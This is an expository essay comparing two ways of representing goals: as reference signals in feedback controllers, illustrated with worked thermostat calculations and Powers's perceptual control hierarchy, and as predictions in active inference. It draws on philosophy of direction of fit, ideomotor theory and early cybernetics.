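# Goals as Reference Signals and Goals as Imagined Perceptions

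## Feedback loops and two ways of representing a goal

A goal is a state of affairs that a person, animal or machine acts to bring about or maintain. To guide action, a goal must be represented in some form inside the system that pursues it, and two proposals about that form recur in control engineering, psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The first is that a goal is a reference signal, an internal value that the system compares with what it currently senses, and the difference drives action. The second is that a goal is an image or prediction of what the system would sense if it succeeded, and the system acts to make it accurate.

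For simple tasks, the two ways of representing a goal can describe the same machine. But only a prediction can turn out false. A reference value is like an order for fish, which doesn't become false when the kitchen has run out. So anyone who identifies goals with predictions has to explain what happens to a goal when the evidence counts against reaching it. The explanation matters for human motivation, where the question is whether people have to expect success in order to try, and for the design of artificial agents, where an engineer has to decide whether to use the same variable for the goal and the forecast.

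### The parts of a feedback loop

A negative-feedback controller senses a quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen level, even when other things affect it. A thermostat does this for room temperature. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken argues that purposeful behaviour in organisms has the same structure. Most of the terms used here come from his diagram of the loop.

The quantity that the system keeps near its level, here the temperature of the room, is the controlled variable. A sensor turns it into a perceptual signal, $p$, the controller's internal measure of that variable. A comparator subtracts the perceptual signal from the reference signal, $r$, and the result is the error signal:

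$$e = r - p$$

An output function turns the error into action. In the simplest case the action $u$ is proportional to the error,

$$u = K e$$

where $K$ is the gain, the amount of action per unit of error. The action changes the controlled variable, which closes the loop. Other things change that variable too, such as cold weather or a crowd of guests. Each of these is a disturbance, $d$: any influence on the controlled variable other than the controller's own action. With an accurate sensor, and once everything has settled,

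$$p = F u + d$$

where $F$ is the effect of each unit of action on the variable. The feedback is negative because error produces action that shrinks the error. If someone reverses the wiring, so that a cold room turns the heater down, the same parts drive the temperature away from the reference.

Action depends on perception in one equation and perception depends on action in the other, and both hold at the same time. Solving them together gives

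$$p = \frac{KF}{1+KF}\,r + \frac{1}{1+KF}\,d$$

The product $KF$ is the loop gain. When it is large, the first fraction is close to one and the second close to zero, so the perceptual signal stays near the reference almost regardless of the disturbance. The action is then close to $(r-d)/F$, so it varies opposite to the disturbance, although nothing in the loop measures the disturbance. Marken treats these two results as the distinguishing marks of a working control system.

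The parts of the loop affect one another at the same time, with no first step, so it is misleading to read the loop as a sequence of stimulus and response. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) illustrates this with blood sugar. A sugary meal disturbs the glucose level, which the body is already regulating, and the error changes the glucose level while the glucose level changes the error.

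The reference signal specifies what the perceptual signal should be, not what it will be. A thermostat's occupant sets the reference signal with a dial. William T. Powers, a control engineer, built a theory of behaviour on the claim that organisms set their own reference signals.

### A heated room

Suppose the reference is 20 °C and the outside temperature is 0 °C. The heater supplies at most 3 kW, and the room loses 0.1 kW for each degree it is warmer than outside. Holding the room at 20 °C therefore takes 2 kW, which is within the heater's range. The controller has a proportional gain of 2 kW per degree of error.

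From a cold start the error is 20 degrees and the formula calls for 40 kW. The heater delivers its 3 kW and keeps delivering it until the room reaches 18.5 °C, where the error has shrunk to 1.5 degrees and the formula calls for exactly 3 kW. After that the heater eases off. The temperature stops rising when heat in equals heat lost:

$$2\,(20 - T) = 0.1\,T, \qquad T = \frac{40}{2.1} \approx 19.05$$

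So the room settles near 19 °C, almost a degree short. A purely proportional controller would supply no heat at exactly 20 °C, where the error is zero, so it needs some error to keep the heater running, however strong the heater is. In the notation above, $F$ is 10 degrees per kilowatt, the loop gain is 20, and the shortfall is 20/21 of a degree. *First-order system with proportional control*, a worked computer notebook, derives the same rule, an offset of $1/(1+K)$ for a target of one unit, and notes that the offset doesn't depend on how fast the system responds. A room with thick stone walls would take longer to reach 19.05 °C but would still settle there.

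A higher gain shrinks the shortfall. At 10 kW per degree, the room would settle at about 19.8 °C. But Marken points out that a loop with higher gain has to respond more slowly if it is to control properly. A fast, high-gain loop tends to overshoot and oscillate.

The usual remedy is to add integral action, which responds to the error accumulated over time:

$$u = K e + K_i \int e \, dt$$

While the room is below 20 °C, the integral keeps growing, and the heater puts out more than it would with the proportional term alone. The output can hold steady only when the integral stops growing, which happens only when the error is zero. The room then sits at 20 °C, the proportional term contributes nothing, and the accumulated integral accounts for the whole 2 kW. Engineers keep the proportional term because integral action alone removes the leftover error but can make the response slow and oscillating,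 as in the example in the course notes *PI control*.

Now let the weather change, and then let someone open a window, which raises the loss to 0.3 kW per degree.

| Situation | Controller | Final temperature | Heater output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window closed, 0 °C outside | proportional | 19.05 °C | 1.90 kW |
| Window closed, −5 °C outside | proportional | 18.81 °C | 2.38 kW |
| Window closed, 0 °C outside | proportional and integral | 20 °C | 2.00 kW |
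| Window closed, −5 °C outside | proportional and integral | 20 °C | 2.50 kW |
| Window open, 0 °C outside | either | 10 °C | 3.00 kW (maximum) |

Under proportional control, a five-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by a quarter of a degree. With the window open, holding 20 °C would take 6 kW, but the heater can supply only 3 kW. The room stays at 10 °C, where heat in and heat out balance, for as long as the window is open.

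At that point, the controller's reference signal is 20, its perceptual signal is 10, and its error signal is 10. If it has integral action, it also holds a growing total of past error, which engineers call integrator windup and which causes trouble once the window closes. All of these quantities describe the present or the past except the reference, which doesn't describe anything. No component represents the claim that the room will reach 20 °C. The heater still runs at full power, which keeps the room at 10 °C rather than 0 °C and so halves its distance from the unreachable goal.

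### The goal as a prediction

The rival design starts from the same mismatch. The system contains a prediction, or an image, of the room at 20 °C, but the thermometer reads 10 °C. The system can remove the discrepancy by changing the prediction or by using the heater to change the room.

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between a model's predictions and its sensory input. A goal is represented as a prediction of what the agent will sense. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes action as the fulfilment of predictions, in which muscles and glands ultimately produce the predicted bodily sensations. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes a claim by some of the theory's defenders that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and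 beliefs or predictions".

The arithmetic barely changes, since a predicted 20 minus an observed 10 is still 10. But the feedback controller uses 20 only as the reference and has a separate signal for the actual temperature, whereas the prediction design, at least in its pure form, uses a single state as both the target and its estimate of the room's temperature.

If the prediction responds to the 10 °C reading as predictions ordinarily do, it moves to 10 °C. The mismatch then disappears, so nothing drives the heater and the goal is lost. If the prediction stays at 20 °C despite the reading, the heater keeps running, but the system's estimate of the room's temperature is wrong by ten degrees. A compromise at 15 °C is still a false estimate, and it drives the heater less strongly.

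The false belief may do no harm if the only aim is a warm room. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) simulated a controller of this kind that moved a block to a target position. The controller's estimates of the block's position and velocity were very inaccurate, but the block still reached the target, even when an outside force pushed on it. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) reports that the standard industrial controller, which combines proportional and integral action with a term for the error's rate of change, is mathematically a special case of the predictive scheme.

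Representing a goal as an estimate of the current state causes a problem when another part of the system needs an accurate estimate. Suppose the same system also runs a greenhouse alarm, meant to sound below 12 °C. If the alarm uses the estimate that drives the heater, it stays silent at 10 °C. People also seem to need accurate estimates much of the time while they pursue a goal. Yon and colleagues point to reaching experiments in which people monitor a movement and correct it after an unexpected perturbation. To do that, a person has to register where the hand is while aiming for where it should be. The predictive account explains ordinary movement by giving incoming sensation less weight until the prediction comes true, but Yon and colleagues describe this weighting as zero-sum, so giving the prediction more weight leaves less for the evidence against it. Strengthening a prediction so that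 it works as a goal therefore makes it harder for evidence to correct it as a belief.

A second problem concerns learning. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), relay an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein about a thirsty agent that drinks because it predicts that it drinks when thirsty. For the prediction to drive action, the agent must not treat a long spell without water as evidence against it. Yet the agent should drop the prediction at once when it learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include exceptions ("unless the water is contaminated"), but the list has no obvious end. An agent with a separate desire can change what it wants to drink without changing its beliefs.

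One repair is to specify a time for the prediction. "The room will be at 20 °C in an hour" doesn't conflict with a reading of 10 °C now. This works while the room is warming up but fails with the window open. If the room is still at 10 °C after several hours at full power, the evidence supports a prediction of 10 °C for the next hour. The other repair is to keep the image without claiming that it describes the room at any time. An imagined perception of a warm room, used only for comparison, is compatible with any temperature reading. But it then functions as a reference signal, in a richer format than a single number. The difficulty comes from treating the image as a prediction rather than from using an image.

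### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers have a vocabulary for what the number 20 is doing in each design. A belief represents things as being a certain way, and it is true or false according to whether they are. A forecast is a belief about what will in fact happen, open to revision by evidence. A desire is satisfied or unsatisfied, and on the most widely held theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. (Disposed only: someone may crave a mango and not be willing to go to the shop.)

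Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire is fulfilled when the world matches it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. The best-known illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001), in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words, but if the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, and if it doesn't match the record, the mistake is in the record.

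Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a test of how a mental state responds to a contrary perception. A belief tends to disappear, while a desire tends to endure and dispose its owner to change the facts. The thermostat's reference signal behaves like a desire, because it endures when the room is at 10 °C and keeps the heater on. Its perceptual signal follows the thermometer, as a belief would. This comparison of roles doesn't imply that thermostats want anything. The stubborn prediction of 20 °C also passes the test for desire, even though it is called a prediction.

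Sobel and Copp doubt that the test can define either state, because some beliefs persist despite contrary appearances and some desires don't. They give good examples. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. Fred agrees that the black clouds look like rain but remains certain that it won't rain. Sue wants her football team to win, but she stops supporting it whenever it starts losing. A defender of goals as predictions could use these cases to argue that the prediction of 20 °C is a belief that persists in the same way as Fred's.

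That may be so, but Fred's stubbornness is a fault in a belief. Direction of fit can also be read normatively, as a matter of which side ought to change when the two don't match. The two designs still differ on this reading, because a measurement of 10 °C makes the prediction mistaken but not the reference signal. Sobel and Copp object to this version too, because it assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that it was supposed to explain. Their objection counts against using direction of fit to define belief and desire from scratch, but the distinction works well enough for sorting the signals in a controller, where one can look up what each signal does.

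The distinction is also useful for describing people, because some cases are hard to describe with only one kind of state. Yon and colleagues cite drug users who feel compelled to take a substance they expect no pleasure from, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about goals and predictions often run together three things that an agent might need. The room helps to pull them apart.

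A system can settle at a steady state without representing it as a goal. If the thermostat is removed and the heater is fixed at 2 kW, the room still settles at 20 °C on a 0 °C day, though nothing in it represents 20 °C. On a −5 °C day it settles at 15 °C, and no process opposes the change. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how the brain regulates the body, distinguishes a settling point, where inflow and outflow happen to balance, from a set point, to which a regulator works to return. Both can produce steady outcomes, so telling them apart requires disturbing the system and watching how it responds.

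The proportional controller makes no predictions, since it uses only the present error. The integral term adds past errors. The rate-of-change term in industrial controllers comes closest to prediction, because it in effect extends the current trend a little way forward. In the room with the open window the trend is flat, so the extrapolated temperature is 10 °C, not the goal temperature. Researchers disagree about how well a controller can work without prediction. Mansell and Carey describe Marken's model of baseball fielders, which gets to the ball by controlling two features of the ball's image on the retina, without using physics or estimating where the ball will land. Sennesh and colleagues hold that a controller needs an internal model of what it controls to perform well.

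The question of whether an agent must believe it will succeed is easy to confuse with the question about prediction, because a goal and a forecast can each fail to match the facts. Sennesh and colleagues distinguish control error, the gap between the actual state and the reference, from prediction error, the gap between the actual state and what the system expected. In their example, a dodgeball player sees a ball coming straight at her and expects it to hit her, but is too slow to get out of the way. She predicted the hit correctly, but it still knocks her off her intended course. If she instead catches a ball by luck, she meets her goal even though her prediction was wrong.

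The same can happen in the room. With a small model of the heater's limit and the rate of heat loss, the thermostat can calculate that the room will stay at 10 °C (3 kW divided by 0.3 kW per degree). The room does stay at 10 °C, so the prediction error is zero. But the reference is still 20 °C, so the control error is ten degrees and the heater runs at full power. This machine represents its goal and accurately predicts that it will not reach it. A better controller could use that prediction to alert someone to close the window, or to lower the reference and save fuel.

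## How a future state can direct present action: from ideomotor theory to cybernetics

People act to bring about states that don't exist yet. Causes come before their effects, so something already present must start the action. Nineteenth-century psychologists thought it was an idea of the action's effects. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, proposed instead that signals from the goal direct the agent. Philosophers soon pointed out that some goals can't send signals.

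### The idea that produces the movement

Ideomotor theory holds that the idea of a movement's sensory effects tends to produce the movement. Hermann Lotze published a version in 1852, and Emil Harless published another in 1861. William James gave the theory its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

The mechanism begins with learning. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) gives the example of someone whose hand closes round a cup for the first time. The movement can't be intentional, because the learner doesn't yet know what it will look or feel like. But the motor pattern driving the hand is still active when the sight and feel of the grasp arrive, and this overlap links the pattern to those sensations. When the person later thinks of grasping the cup, the codes for the sensations become active, and activation spreads from them to the motor pattern.

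James likewise thought that people must first make movements involuntarily, because they later use the memories of those movements to move at will. He also thought that every idea of a movement starts the movement to some degree, and starts it fully unless a conflicting idea holds it back. His example is a man in bed on a freezing morning in an unheated room. The man may reproach himself for an hour without stirring, because thinking of getting up also makes him think of the cold. Then his attention wanders, he forgets the cold, and he finds that he has got up.

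James did connect the will with belief at the start of his chapter on it, where he said that people who desire something merely wish for it if they sense that they can't attain it, and will it if they believe that it is in their power. But the mechanism he went on to describe doesn't include this belief. An idea of a movement triggers the movement whether or not the person expects it to achieve anything. Lotze, whom James quotes, noticed that people watching billiards move their arms slightly as the player shoots, though they can hardly expect to affect the ball.

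Elsewhere in the *Principles*, James describes behavior that the mechanism doesn't explain. Air bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but under an upturned jar of water they rise to the top of the jar and stay there. A frog at the bottom, running short of breath, also swims straight up, but when it meets the glass it explores, goes back down and finds a way round the rim. The frog keeps the same goal while varying its means, and James took this to be the mark of a mind.

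The idea of reaching air might trigger the frog's first upward strokes, since upward strokes have led to air before, but under the jar they lead to glass. If the idea only triggered movements, it would keep triggering the same strokes, and the frog would stay stuck under the jar like the bubbles. To abandon one route and try another, the frog has to register that it hasn't reached the air. Hommel makes this criticism more generally, arguing that ideomotor theory explains how an intention selects a movement but does little to explain how the agent knows that the movement worked.

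### Experiments on anticipated effects

Stimulus–response psychologists dismissed ideomotor theory, and Edward Thorndike ridiculed it in 1913. Much of the experimental evidence for it dates from the 1990s and later. If people select a movement by activating an idea of its effects, those effects should influence how quickly people start the movement, even though the effects occur only afterward.

Kunde (2001) tested this in *Response-effect compatibility in manual choice reaction tasks*. Participants pressed one of four keys in a row, depending on the colour they saw. Each press lit up one of four positions in a row on a screen. Participants started to respond sooner when the lit position matched the key's position. In another experiment, they pressed a key softly or forcefully and heard a quiet or loud tone, and they were faster when forceful presses produced the loud tone. The light or tone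 came after the press, so seeing or hearing it couldn't have sped up that press, but anticipating it based on earlier presses could have.

Elsner and Hommel (2001), in *Effect anticipation and action control*, tested the link in the other direction. Participants first pressed a left or right key as they chose, and one key produced a high tone and the other a low tone. In the second phase, the tones were the signals to respond. Participants who had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it were faster than those with the opposite assignment. Other participants, who could choose either key, tended to choose the one that had produced the tone they had just heard. So perceiving an effect favours the movement that used to cause it. For ideomotor theory to hold, thinking of the effect must favour that movement too.

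Hommel also cites brain imaging. Areas that process facial features become active before people make a facial movement, and areas that respond to houses become active before people make a movement that will bring up a picture of a house. He concedes that this activity could be a by-product that plays no part in producing the movement.

The experiments have another limit, which matters more for the nature of goals. Kunde's participants were asked to press the correct key, not to light up a particular position on the screen. The light reliably followed the keypress, so they had every reason to expect it. The results show that people anticipate the effects of what they are about to do, but this anticipation might be a forecast or an imagined perception without any prediction that the effect will occur. The two have the same content in these tasks, so to separate them, an experimenter would have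 to ask people to try for an effect they think unlikely.

### One code for selecting and checking

In Hommel's theory, GOALIATH, the brain stores an action as an "event file" that links a motor pattern with codes for its sensory consequences, and often with codes for the situation and the accompanying feeling. He counts anything as a goal if it lets an agent represent aspects of an outcome in advance, react to a difference between the expected and the actual outcome, and behave differently in the same surroundings.

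Ideomotor learning supplies the advance representation of an action's effects. To explain how people react when the actual effects differ, Hommel turns to comparator models, which descend from cybernetics. In these models, a goal produces both a motor command and a prediction of the resulting sensations. Comparing the prediction with the actual feedback then gives an error. There is good evidence that people do something like this. Participants who press the wrong key often press the right one straight afterwards without being told to, and even when they don't, they respond more slowly on the next trial.

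Comparator models don't explain how a goal selects the movements that would achieve it, while ideomotor theory leaves out how feedback is checked against the goal. Hommel fills both gaps by using the same effect codes first to select the event file and then as the standard for judging the feedback. James's frog could then begin with upward strokes because it associates them with air, and detect when it reaches the glass that the air hasn't come.

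Hommel doesn't think that anticipating an outcome and checking the result are enough for a goal, because a movement that a stimulus triggers automatically could involve both. They also don't explain why the same person, faced with the same cup, sometimes reaches for it and sometimes doesn't. GOALIATH explains this with selection criteria, which come from biological drives, acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and temporary aims such as an experimenter's instructions. Event files compete, and the one whose effect codes best match the criteria wins. The criteria vary in strength over time and can conflict, so the winning action is a compromise, and Hommel doesn't expect a series of such actions to be very coherent.

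The criteria correspond fairly well to desires, and the effect codes to beliefs. An effect code records what a movement has brought about before, and further experience can revise it. A thirsty person's criterion for something to drink persists even if every movement she knows of leads to an empty cup. However, this separation disappears in the comparison with feedback. Hommel describes comparator models as representing the "wanted or expected" feedback, without distinguishing the two. The distinction matters whenever someone tries for an outcome she doesn't expect, because control error then differs from prediction error.

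### Signals from the goal

The cybernetic account of purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They wanted a definition of purpose that applied to both animals and machines and relied only on observable behaviour. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

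Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were mainly interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo uses signals from the target to correct its course throughout its run. A snake's strike at a frog is also purposeful, but the snake may get no feedback from the frog once the strike has begun. They also distinguished feedback from prediction, so in their scheme an agent can have a purpose without predicting anything. An amoeba only follows the source it responds to, while a cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be.

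As evidence that the nervous system uses feedback, they pointed to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth in ever larger arcs until the water spills. A machine with badly adjusted feedback fails in the same way.

Feedback made purpose scientifically respectable because the signals that correct an action arrive before the action succeeds, so no cause has to lie in the future. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is careless about where those signals come from, stating that if a goal is to be attained, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior".

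The philosopher Richard Taylor objected, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), that the thing an agent seeks may not exist. People have searched for the philosopher's stone, and someone can look in a drawer for matches that ran out last week. Both searches have a purpose, but no signal reaches the searcher from the missing object. Israel Scheffler developed the objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), using the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole that has no mouse in it. The cat can't be moving towards a definite relation with a mouse that isn't there. Scheffler also raised the converse difficulty that behaviour ending in a relation to one object ends in relations to many others. A cat that catches its mouse also reaches the skirting board, and the 1943 definition gives no reason to call only the mouse its goal.

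### The goal as a present signal

The phrase "signals from the goal" mistakenly combines a perceptual signal with a reference signal. Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines. The signal it receives from the ship is a perceptual signal, which measures the angle between its heading and the source of the sound. Its reference signal is an angle of zero, which the designers built in. If no ship is there, the torpedo has nothing to perceive, but it still has its reference, and the designers can make it circle until it picks up a sound.

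The same distinction explains how a cat can wait for a mouse that isn't there. Something in the cat specifies the perception of a mouse, the cat perceives an empty hole, and the difference keeps it waiting. Both the specification and the perception exist now, inside the cat, so the absent mouse doesn't have to cause anything. Impossible goals can guide action in the same way. Someone trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compass, can see that each attempt falls short, and that failure can prompt another attempt even though none could succeed. Scheffler's other difficulty also becomes easier. The mouse, rather than the skirting board, is the goal because the cat would keep hunting if it reached the skirting board without a mouse.

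Placing the goal inside the agent, as Powers later did, leaves several things unexplained, including what makes an internal state about mice, for example, rather than something else. A thermostat's setting is about temperature because the thermostat is wired to a thermometer. An alchemist seeking the philosopher's stone has no sensor for it and has never perceived one. He may have a test, such as whether the stone turns lead into gold, and his goal is then to perceive the test succeed. This works for goals whose achievement the agent could recognise, but it is less clear how to explain other goals.

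It is also unclear where the reference comes from. The occupant of a house sets the thermostat's reference, but nobody sets one for the cat. Hommel names drives, needs and instructions as some of the sources, but this doesn't explain how any of them produces a particular standard. Another open question is how the system chooses a way to reduce the error. A thermostat with one heater has only one possible response, but the frog under the jar could swim in any direction, and the size of its error doesn't indicate which one to take.

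Behaviour that looks purposeful also does not prove that an agent contains a goal. Hommel borrows this warning from Valentino Braitenberg, who in the 1980s imagined simple vehicles with their sensors wired to their motors. Near a lamp, such a vehicle moves in ways that observers would describe as wanting or fearing the light, though it contains nothing they could reasonably call a goal. An observer who uses only the 1943 test of outward behaviour could credit it with a purpose.

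### Does the consequence cause the action?

The idea that a goal acts from the future has returned, as a deliberate paradox, in theoretical work on artificial agents. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that "agency is time travel". An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and uses them to choose how to act. In that sense, he argues, the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first in physical time.

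A gardener carries her pots into the garage in the afternoon because frost would kill them overnight. If they would have survived outdoors, she would have left them there. Her action seems to depend on what would happen to the pots that night. Such dependence is ordinarily a good sign of a cause, so this case favours the view that a future event can cause a present action.

Garrabrant's phrase came up again in an online discussion that seems to date from late 2025 or soon after. One participant responded with the example of a thermostat in a room with an open window. The thermostat does the same thing whether or not the room will ever warm up, so success can't cause the action.

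A defender of Garrabrant can reply that his definition covers only agents that model consequences, and that a thermostat models none. The critic answered that agents that make predictions act on their present ideas about the future, so if they don't know about an obstacle, they carry out the plan and it fails. If the gardener wrongly expects frost, she moves the pots on a night when they would have been safe, and if a frost comes that nobody forecast, she leaves them out and they die. Her action always follows her expectation, and it suits the weather only when that expectation is right. When she correctly expects frost, it is because present conditions, such as a clear sky and a mass of cold air, lead to both her expectation and the frost.

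Garrabrant's own solution is close to this. He proposes that an abstract model of the consequences comes causally before the action, which comes before the actual consequences. The order matters to him because of puzzles in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on what it predicts an agent will choose. The agent chooses after the predictor has acted, yet shouldn't reason as though its choice made no difference. Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract model of the choice comes before the predictor acts.

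He doesn't claim to have made this precise. In the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, arrows run from earlier things to later ones. "The pots survive" is a coarse summary of a detailed physical state, and the arrow should run from the details to the summary because the details determine it. In the agent, however, the summary has to come first. One could draw the summary twice, once before the details and once after, but the MIRI essay points out that nothing in the diagram would then stop someone from swapping the two copies. In the gardener's case, at least, the copies can be told apart. If the garage turns out to be as cold as the garden, her model still contains living pots when the real ones are dead. The model isn't a summary of what happened to them, and only the model influenced what she did.

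Arguing with the critic, Vidal held that to do something deliberately and successfully, an agent needs a somewhat stable goal, and its perceptions have to converge on that goal when it uses it as a reference. Suppose someone throws a ball at your face. You can use catching the ball as a goal, but not having the wind blow it aside, because you can't control the wind, or leaping up to kick it away, because you don't know kung fu.

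Another comment in the discussion put a similar idea in terms of prediction. What you forecast about your own future has to take account of what you will do, and what you do depends on what you forecast. You can therefore settle only on a forecast that leads you to make it true, which the comment called an attractor. If $f$ is the forecast, $a(f)$ the action you take when you hold it, and $o(a)$ the outcome of that action, the requirement is

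$$f = o(a(f))$$

It is sensible to require that a forecast be self-consistent, meaning that it still comes true when you act on it. If you expect a ball to miss you, so you stand still and it hits you, your forecast fails this test. But the test doesn't pick out a goal. If you expect to catch the ball, you raise your hands and catch it, and if you expect it to hit you, you freeze and it hits you. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but you want only the catch, so something other than self-consistency has to favour it.

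The condition also doesn't cover everything that people pursue. Most football penalties are scored, and goalkeepers know it. A keeper who expects to be beaten still dives to make the save, and is usually beaten. Her forecast is therefore stable in the required sense, but it isn't a forecast of the save she is trying to make. Vidal's own claim is safer because it concerns success, and nobody succeeds in reaching a state that their perceptions never reach. The claim is good advice on choosing what to aim for, but it doesn't show that an agent can pursue only what it will achieve. Vidal's kung-fu example suggests the opposite, since the unlucky person is already jumping when she realises that she can't do the kick.

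Vidal also argued that an agent, from its own point of view, can't tell the world from its model of the world. His example was a thermostat, which has no representation of windows, so from its point of view the set temperature is its destiny. The critic replied that people discover the difference whenever the world surprises them. Vidal answered that a surprise also happens within the model, when a perception contradicts a prediction and the agent revises the model to fit. A robot vacuum cleaner on its back, spinning its wheels, can't make that revision. Vidal suggested that the world has just become incomprehensible to the machine, though an onlooker can see that its model no longer fits the facts.

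Even if Vidal is right about this, the goal and the forecast remain distinct, because an agent's model can hold one state that specifies a catch and another that predicts a miss. Vidal also asked whether the difference between goal and perception causes the action directly, or whether a homunculus, a little person in the head, has to notice it first. In the simplest case, an old-fashioned thermostat, the difference causes the action directly. The position of a pair of electrical contacts sets the reference. Temperature bends a metal strip between them, and when the strip touches a contact or comes away from it, the heating switches on or off.

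## Powers's reference signals, memory and imagination

A person can set a thermostat's reference, but an animal has to set its own. In 1960 two groups published theories in which one of a person's goals sets others. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as built from a unit they called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, tests again, and stops once the head is flush. The hitting contains smaller TOTE units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down.

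The other theory came from Powers, R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland, whose two papers open Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989). Their loop has no exit and keeps comparing and acting for as long as the goal lasts. It has to, because a hand held out of a car window, unlike a nail hammered flush, doesn't stay in place by itself.

Splitting a loop into separate steps can also make it fail. Suppose the proportional controller in the heated room, with a loop gain of 20 and 0 °C outside, reads the thermometer, sets the heater, and waits for the room to settle before reading again. When the room is at 0 °C, the formula gives a power above the heater's 3 kW maximum, so the heater runs at 3 kW and the room settles at 30 °C. The next reading is far too high, so the heater shuts off and the room cools back to 0 °C. The room alternates between these two temperatures forever, although the same controller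 and heater hold it near 19 °C when they work continuously.

Powers worked out the general condition in a later paper. If the output jumps all the way to its newly computed value at each step, and nothing limits it, each step multiplies the distance from the steady state by the loop gain. The loop then settles only if its gain is below one, which is too weak to control much. The cure is to let the output move only a fraction $s$ of the way at each step. With a loop gain of $L$, each step then multiplies the distance from the steady state by

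$$1 - s(1+L)$$

With a loop gain of 20, a fraction of 1/21 takes the room from 0 °C to 19.05 °C in one step, while any fraction above 2/21 makes the temperature swing more and more widely. Hammering works in steps because each blow drives the nail only a little way.

### How one loop sets another's reference

A higher loop can't just add a push to the muscles that a lower loop is using, because the lower loop would cancel most of it as a disturbance. In the 1960 theory, the higher loop's output therefore sets the lower loop's reference signal. Powers later wrote that "the command is not to do, but to sense".

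His example is a driver reaching up to adjust the rear-view mirror. The higher loop controls the gap between hand and mirror, with a reference of zero. The lower loop controls the height of the hand. (A real hand needs at least three such loops, one for each dimension of space.) To put invented numbers on it, suppose the mirror is 50 cm above the steering wheel, the lower loop has a loop gain of 9, and the weight of the arm would by itself lower the hand by 40 cm. By the formula for a settled loop, a height reference of $r$ centimetres brings the hand to

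$$h = 0.9\,r - 4$$

The hand starts at 23 cm, with a reference of 30 cm. The higher loop adds the remaining gap to the height reference, lets the lower loop settle, and repeats.

| Step | Height reference (cm) | Height of hand (cm) | Gap to mirror (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 23 | 27 |
| 1 | 57 | 47.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 49.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 59.97 | 49.97 | 0.03 |

The reference approaches 60 cm and the hand approaches 50 cm. The lower loop never removes its error, because holding the arm up takes an error of 10 cm. The driver still reaches the mirror, because the higher loop's error depends only on the gap.

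A bag hung on the driver's wrist would lower the hand by another 18 cm if nothing opposed it. The lower loop lets the hand sag by only 1.8 cm, and the higher loop removes that sag by raising the height reference to 62 cm. If the mirror were 9 cm higher, the reference would rise to 70 cm. In either case, the higher loop has no signal for the weight of the arm or the bag. It is also slower than the lower loop, which has nearly always finished correcting by the time the higher loop changes the reference.

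Powers, Clark and McFarland describe a demonstration that needs only two people. One holds an arm out and agrees to swing it down as fast as possible on feeling a push. The other rests a hand on the arm and suddenly pushes it down. The arm springs back up towards its old position before it swings down, and they report that people can't suppress this upward movement. They explain that a fast loop keeps correcting the arm towards the old reference until a slower loop replaces that reference.

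This is decent evidence for two levels, but the evidence for the rest of the hierarchy is much weaker. The proposed levels run from the intensity of a sensation, through shapes and movements, to sequences and more abstract things. Powers and his co-authors found them largely by examining their own experience. They counted six in 1960 and conceded that these might be peculiar to "the authors' microcosm". Powers listed nine in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), and a later paper listed ten. The argument about goals only requires at least one loop to be above another.

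### Goals drawn from memory

In the mirror example, the higher loop computes a number and passes it down. The 1960 theory adds a memory between the two loops. Each loop records its own perceptual signals, and the higher loop's output selects one of the lower loop's recordings and replays it as the lower loop's reference. So when the driver reaches for the mirror, the reference for her hand is a replay of what she felt when her hand was there before, and she moves her hand to feel it again.

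Powers later borrowed a term from computing and called the selecting signal an address. In his 1973 chapter on memory, he also restricts the word "memory" to information carried by neural signals that the brain can store and retrieve. He remarks that on a looser definition, big muscles would count as memories of exercise. Learning a skill can permanently change the connections in a loop, but on his definition this isn't a memory, because the connections can't be replayed as a signal.

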